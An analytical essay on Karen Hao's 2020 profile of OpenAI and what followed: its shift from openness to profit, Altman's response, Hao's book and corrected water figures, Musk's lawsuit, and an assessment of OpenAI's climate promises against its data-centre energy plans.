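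The sentence is embarrassing and candid. OpenAI's principles did not forbid it to look after its reputation, and every organisation that lobbies governments wants their trust. But the lines Hao quoted were a proposal to win researchers over by changing how OpenAI spoke to them, when many of those researchers wanted it to publish more and claim less.

### The race to be first

When OpenAI created the capped-profit company and took Microsoft's money, its leaders assured employees that research would go on as before and that selling products was a long way off. Hao reported that this assurance held for a few months, and that by early 2020 Sam Altman was telling staff that OpenAI needed to make money to do research. She also revealed that part of Microsoft's billion dollars was credit that OpenAI could spend only on Microsoft's cloud service.

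OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), the nonprofit's tax return for the same year, still gave its goal as advancing AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This was misleading to ordinary readers, because the nonprofit was carrying out its mission through a company that needed revenue. A lawyer could defend the wording, since the nonprofit and the company were separate bodies.

The leaders said they had no choice because OpenAI lacked rich donors. This was largely true. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts donations to OpenAI in its first four years at about $137 million. Roughly a third came from Musk, and the total was far short of the original pledge. Hao contrasted OpenAI with the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, a nonprofit that could do basic research without selling anything because Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had left it the money.

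But she thought this was only half the explanation. OpenAI was short of money because it had decided to reach AGI before anyone else, and she attributed most of what she had found to that decision. It courted publicity to attract funding and talent, and guarded its research to stay ahead. It bet on ever larger computers because that seemed the fastest route to AGI, whether or not it was the only one.

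Brockman told Hao that he and a few colleagues began to draft a path to AGI in March 2017, and saw that they would have to match the field's rapidly growing use of computing power "in order to stay relevant". They wrote the charter the following year with a new corporate structure already in mind, though most employees did not know this. That weakens the defence that OpenAI had announced its trade-offs beforehand, because it had warned people that it would need substantial resources but not that it planned to get them from investors. People who gave money or took jobs before the charter was published in April 2018 did so without even that warning, on the basis of older and more generous promises.

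OpenAI said in its charter, in a sentence The Next Web quotes, that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, so it had not strictly committed itself to being first. But it argued elsewhere in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on how things went, and staying there takes about as much as trying to win. Hao's explanation therefore needs only a small change of wording. But she did not show that OpenAI had a better choice. If it had published everything, turned down Microsoft and fallen behind, it would have kept its principles but might have had no effect on AGI. Whether that would have been worse depends on how much more careful OpenAI was than its rivals, which is hard to establish because the company tells its staff not to talk.

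Another email that OpenAI later released, and that Hao did not have, suggests that openness was never quite the ideal she took it for. In January 2016, a few weeks after the founding, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* likewise finds that the company regarded openness as an advantage in hiring.

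Legenvre and Autio go further, arguing that OpenAI was never meant to be purely open-source and that its main purpose was to stop a few big technology companies from controlling AI. If they are right, OpenAI's secrecy was less of a betrayal than it looked, and its dependence on Microsoft was more of one. The email also makes part of the story less flattering to OpenAI than Hao's version. She described an ideal that gave way under pressure, but Sutskever had expected from the start to give it up, and OpenAI had not told the public.

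Hao still described Brockman as sincere. She said the same of Dario Amodei, the research director, who seemed to her disturbed by the thought of failing. He admitted that he chose his safety projects largely by instinct. She wrote that the company was full of people who honestly wanted to benefit humanity, and that it still had time to change. This is consistent with her argument, since people can mean well and still give in to the pressures of a race. She ended the profile with Nadja Rhodes, who had been through OpenAI's programme for underrepresented groups and had gone to work in New York. Rhodes said that the company had problems, and that the people there were "earnestly trying".

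## Reactions to the profile, and the climate claim since 2020

Elon Musk responded on Twitter within hours of the profile's publication. He wrote that OpenAI "should be more open", and that he had no control over the company and very little insight into it. He added that his confidence in Dario Amodei on safety was "not high". In a third tweet he said that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla. Mike Brown, writing in Inverse, noted that Musk's tone had changed since August 2018, when he had congratulated OpenAI on a video-game victory.

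Musk's tweets drew attention to the article but added little evidence. He had very little insight into OpenAI, so he was badly placed to judge Amodei, its research director. Inverse pointed out that Hao had been fairly kind about Amodei's intentions. Musk had also once accepted the secrecy he was now complaining about, replying "Yup" to Sutskever's January 2016 email about not sharing the science. Amodei left at the end of 2020 and co-founded a rival laboratory, Anthropic.

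### Altman's email and the three-year silence

Hao obtained the email that Sam Altman sent to staff after the profile appeared, and quoted from it in *Empire of AI*. Altman told them the article was "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He conceded that it was fair to criticise the gap between how people saw OpenAI and what it was really like, but proposed to close it by adjusting what OpenAI said about itself. He said the company should ignore the article for a few weeks and then stress its commitment to its original principles. He defended the new corporate structure and the extra confidentiality as signs that OpenAI could adapt.

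He also suggested presenting the company's planned API, a paid service through which outside programmers could use its models, as a form of openness. That is a very loose use of the word, because API customers can use a model but cannot inspect it, and the company decides who gets access. Still, the API did let many people use models they could not have afforded to run themselves.

Altman was most worried that somebody had leaked internal documents, and he told staff that an investigation had begun. He did not dispute any of Hao's facts in the passages she quoted. In May 2026 she described the email more loosely to Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, saying that Altman also feared for the company's fundraising. That fear is not in the passages in the book, which is the safer source.

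OpenAI also had objections to the profile. An interviewer for Big Think later mentioned to Hao that the company had "quite a few comments" on it, but neither of them said what OpenAI wanted clarified.

OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Hao told Cadwalladr that she thought she had been "quite nice" to the company, and that as a young reporter she was alarmed to lose access. Her mentors advised her not to trade friendly coverage for interviews, and she learned to report on OpenAI through other people. This probably made her more independent, but it also left her relying more on people who talked without permission, and the company lost most of its chances to correct her before she published.

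### Hit piece or fair warning

Inverse called the profile illuminating, and The Next Web said it portrayed a company "buckling under the weight of its grand ambition". Neither did its own reporting, so their agreement does not independently support Hao's findings.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and former president of the main American society for AI research, thought the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. He had criticised OpenAI before, so he was not simply being loyal to it. He was right that Hao had uncovered no scandal, but her finding that OpenAI had kept its scaling results secret was important because OpenAI had promised to be more open than other labs.

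The longest argument took place on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. The forum's readers were not neutral, since Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, had pledged OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one commenter accused Hao of stabbing the company in the back and advised people not to trust her in future. Another suspected that an editor had made the headline and tone harsher.

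Others in the thread thought that this missed the point. One agreed that the tone was harsher than the content but found the main criticisms reasonable. The commenter argued that a company called OpenAI will make people expect openness, and that most of them will never read the charter that qualifies it. The commenter also objected that OpenAI, in announcing its Microsoft deal, had said the two companies would build a platform that "will scale to AGI", without adding "we hope". A reply pointed out that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars. That is true, but it is a weak defence because OpenAI had asked for more trust than those companies.

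### *Empire of AI* and the water error

Hao's book came out in May 2025 and became a bestseller. She had interviewed more than 260 people by then. In 2020 she had described good intentions giving way under pressure, but she later told Big Think that the founders had wanted to dominate AI from the beginning because they disliked Google's dominance, and that the nonprofit gave them a noble story to tell. The founding emails support part of this. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that if somebody was going to build such a technology, it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He could have written that out of ambition, distrust of Google, or both.

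The book also covers workers in Kenya whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for violent and hateful text. Hao went there to meet them, and she told Scientific American that the work had left them traumatised, much like social-media moderators. She calls companies like OpenAI empires because they take land, labour and data from others and justify it with a mission to save everyone.

Reviewers mostly discussed the book on those terms. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, presents the company's ambition as the creation of a global force to rival a colonial power. Coverage continued into December 2026, when Rotkiewicz (2026), in *Mali bogowie AI tracą kontrolę nad własnymi dziełami*, told readers of the Polish weekly Polityka that people who had wanted to redeem humanity had built an empire of product, power and money. The comparison helps describe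 who pays for AI and who profits. It fits less well with Hao's statement to Cadwalladr that American protesters had stalled more than $100 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, because colonised people also resisted but could rarely use planning hearings to stop an empire.

Altman responded to the book much as he had wanted staff to respond to the profile. Shortly before publication, he posted that some books about him were coming out and recommended the two whose authors he had cooperated with. There were three such books, and Hao took the post as advice not to read hers. She told Big Think that the post brought her a lot of attention. OpenAI did not respond to the book.

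The most damaging criticism came from Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington. Hao had written that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, a district of greater Santiago in Chile, might use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's whole population. Masley estimated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* that it would use about 0.22 times as much, making Hao's figure about 4,500 times too high. WIRED (2025) reported that Hao acknowledged a substantial error in November 2025 and thanked him.

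Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave the district's water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. She accepted that she should have noticed. Divided among about 88,000 residents, the uncorrected figure comes to 58 litres a year each, or less than a glass of water a day. Her corrected sum is:

- the data centre could draw 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year
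- the residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019
- the data centre could therefore use about 1.05 times as much as the residents

Hao and Masley still disagree, mostly about which water figure to use. Hao used the maximum Google would be allowed to draw, because there is no agreed way to estimate how much less it would take, and because companies sometimes ask for more later. Amazon, for example, asked the regional government of Aragon in Spain for 48 percent more water for three data centres. Hao's new wording, that the data centre "could use" more water than the population, is defensible, but a reader could easily mistake a legal maximum for a forecast.

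She also corrected a sentence saying that AI might "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That estimate measures water withdrawn, much of which returns to the river after cooling a power station. These errors don't affect her 2020 reporting on OpenAI, which rests on interviews and documents, but they are a good reason to check the book's environmental arithmetic.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

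Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case came to trial in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by turning it into a business. Seetharaman reported that if Musk had won, OpenAI might have had to pay about $150 billion and remove its leaders. After three weeks in court, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

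The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The deadlines for suing were two and three years, depending on the claim, and The Ringer (2026) described old tweets, emails and draft terms suggesting that Musk had felt cheated long before that. He testified that he came to understand the change in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. His February 2020 tweet about openness makes that hard to believe. OpenAI had also published the registration of a for-profit company that Musk created in September 2017 as a possible new home for the laboratory, so he had known for years that a change to for-profit status was under discussion.

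The evidence revealed more than the verdict did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages. The diary was Brockman's, and extracts had become public in January 2026. In late 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk over control, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. He thought that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and changed it three months later, "it was a lie".

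OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively, and people often use diaries to try out thoughts they may later reject. The entries do show that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while helping to decide the company's future, which the profile had not reported. They also show him worrying about honesty, which fits Hao's impression that he was sincere, but they don't prove which motive prevailed. They support her account of the timing, in which the leaders already had a new structure in mind when they wrote the charter in 2018.

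Altman fared worse. According to Seetharaman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy. Several of the witnesses had fallen out with him, though one would also expect that if the accusation were true.

*Karen Hao* (2026), the blog Prophecy Update's copy of an interview she gave in London a few days after the trial, says that Hao felt vindicated by it, though "vindicated" was the interviewer's word. Hao said, "It was good to see lots of what I had discovered being laid out." This is a reasonable claim about the facts she reported. The trial gave less support to her later view that the founders sought domination from the start, since each side accused the other of that.

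By the time of the trial, OpenAI had restructured and no longer capped investors' returns. Fortune reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the business and Microsoft 27 percent. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board, so it had more control than its stake alone would give it.

### Whether OpenAI still promises to help the climate

The climate claim has lasted longer than the capped-profit company, but it has become less prominent. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, which promised to support work on climate change, cancer detection and cyber threats. Slides posted by the Department of Energy (2023) repeat that promise. Altman went much further in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, predicting that "fixing the climate" and other triumphs would eventually become commonplace.

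A year later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he used other examples. With 10 gigawatts of computing power, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer or give every student on earth a tutor. When Brockman spoke to John Collison on Cheeky Pint in 2025, he did not mention climate change, but he imagined a whole data centre being used to find a cure for one kind of cancer. He also said he had expected medicine to be one of the last fields in which AI would be useful, which is surprising because it was one of the two examples he gave Hao.

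Brockman did discuss energy on Cheeky Pint, but he was talking about powering data centres, not cutting emissions. He said that a shortage of electricity might well hold AI back, that OpenAI was campaigning for far more of it, and that America had to build it to remain competitive. Collison objected that permits and power stations could not be scaled up as fast as software. Brockman answered, "Let's see how fusion pans out."

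The OpenAI Foundation's spending follows the same pattern. It has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and the other for making society more resilient to AI. Some of that money might benefit the climate indirectly, but neither programme's title mentions climate change, which would be odd for an organisation that regarded it as its leading example. The simplest explanation is that AI was already helping patients and students by 2025, so OpenAI's leaders could point to results in health and education but not on climate.

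### Thirty gigawatts

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. If it ran all of that at full power all year, it would use

30 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 263 terawatt-hours

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put the electricity use of data centres at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total. OpenAI's plan would therefore take slightly under 1 percent of the electricity the world used that year, and more than all data centres together used in 2018, the year before Brockman and Sutskever talked to Hao. This is an upper limit, because data centres rarely run at full power. Most of the planned capacity also did not yet exist, as OpenAI had only about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025.

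Hao told Scientific American that Altman wanted 250 gigawatts by 2033, at an estimated cost of $10 trillion. She compared this with the 5.5 gigawatts that New York City uses on average. Drawing 250 gigawatts all year would use about 2,190 terawatt-hours, equal to 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The agency expected all data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Altman's figure is better read as an ambition than a plan, since nobody has explained who would pay for it.

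Carbon emissions from the 30 gigawatts would depend on how the power is generated. Hao expected it to come mainly from fossil fuels, and said that American utilities were already extending the lives of coal and gas plants to serve data centres. The agency forecast that, worldwide, renewables would meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand up to 2030, and coal and gas over 40 percent. At the 2024 average for the world's grids, about 0.445 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, generating 263 terawatt-hours a year would emit around 117 million tonnes annually, or about 0.3 percent of the world's emissions.

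That makes Sutskever's wager harder to win than it looked in 2019, but not hopeless. Suppose OpenAI ran these data centres for ten years to reach AGI and emitted about 1.2 billion tonnes. An AGI that then cut the world's emissions by 1 percent for a decade would save about 3.7 billion tonnes, so the attempt would need roughly a one-in-three chance of success for its expected savings to match its emissions. If the AGI cut emissions by 10 percent, a chance of about 3 percent would be enough. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because it attributes all the emissions to the pursuit of AGI, when much of the capacity would go to answering customers' questions and writing their software, which they value for its own sake.

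Altman has accepted part of the criticism. At an event in India in February 2026, he dismissed popular claims about how much water ChatGPT uses, but said concern about AI's total energy use was fair and that the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. This position is sensible, and it relies on existing technologies to cut emissions.

Hao's objection has hardly changed since 2019. She asked Scientific American how long people should accept real harm for a speculative benefit, and said that about 75 percent of long-standing researchers outside industry did not think the field was on a path to AGI. The survey she seems to have meant, published in early 2025, asked the narrower question of whether scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI. AI has also advanced a lot since then, so her argument now depends less on whether AGI is possible than on whether anyone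 would use it to cut emissions.

### Estimated savings and measured ones

The best case for AI helping the climate comes from the same International Energy Agency report. It estimated that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that this would rise to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew very fast. It also estimated that existing AI applications, such as tuning factory equipment, planning freight routes and controlling heating, could avoid about 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted them.

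On those numbers, AI would save several times the emissions it produced. But the agency was describing what could happen, and warned that there was no momentum towards adoption on that scale. It also warned that the applications might lead people to do more of what causes emissions, such as commuting further because self-driving cars make it pleasant. The estimate covers applications that already existed in 2025, so it doesn't show what AGI would add.

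AI has helped climate and energy research. In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a program trained on decades of weather records that could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. It beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 percent of the measures the researchers compared. Better forecasts help grid operators rely on wind and solar power and keep fewer gas plants running in reserve. Other programs have proposed new materials and learned to control the hot plasma inside experimental fusion reactors. Hao approves of this kind of work, and praised AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, to Scientific American as a specialised system trained on a fairly modest number of chips.

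A better forecast reduces carbon emissions only if someone burns less fuel because of it, and that effect is rarely measured. In one of the clearest trials, Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where planes would leave contrails, the thin clouds that trap heat, and pilots on 70 test flights changed altitude to avoid them. Satellite images showed 54 percent fewer contrails than on comparable flights. The flights that changed course burned about 2 percent more fuel, so the trial reduced one source of warming but slightly increased carbon dioxide emissions.

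Total emissions have still risen. Google reported that its greenhouse-gas emissions were 48 percent higher in 2023 than in 2019, and blamed data centres and its supply chain. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that the world's fossil-fuel emissions reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Emissions might have been even higher without AI, so these totals do not prove that it has saved nothing. Measuring its effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, as the airline trial did with its other flights. That is much harder for a power grid, and harder still for a country.
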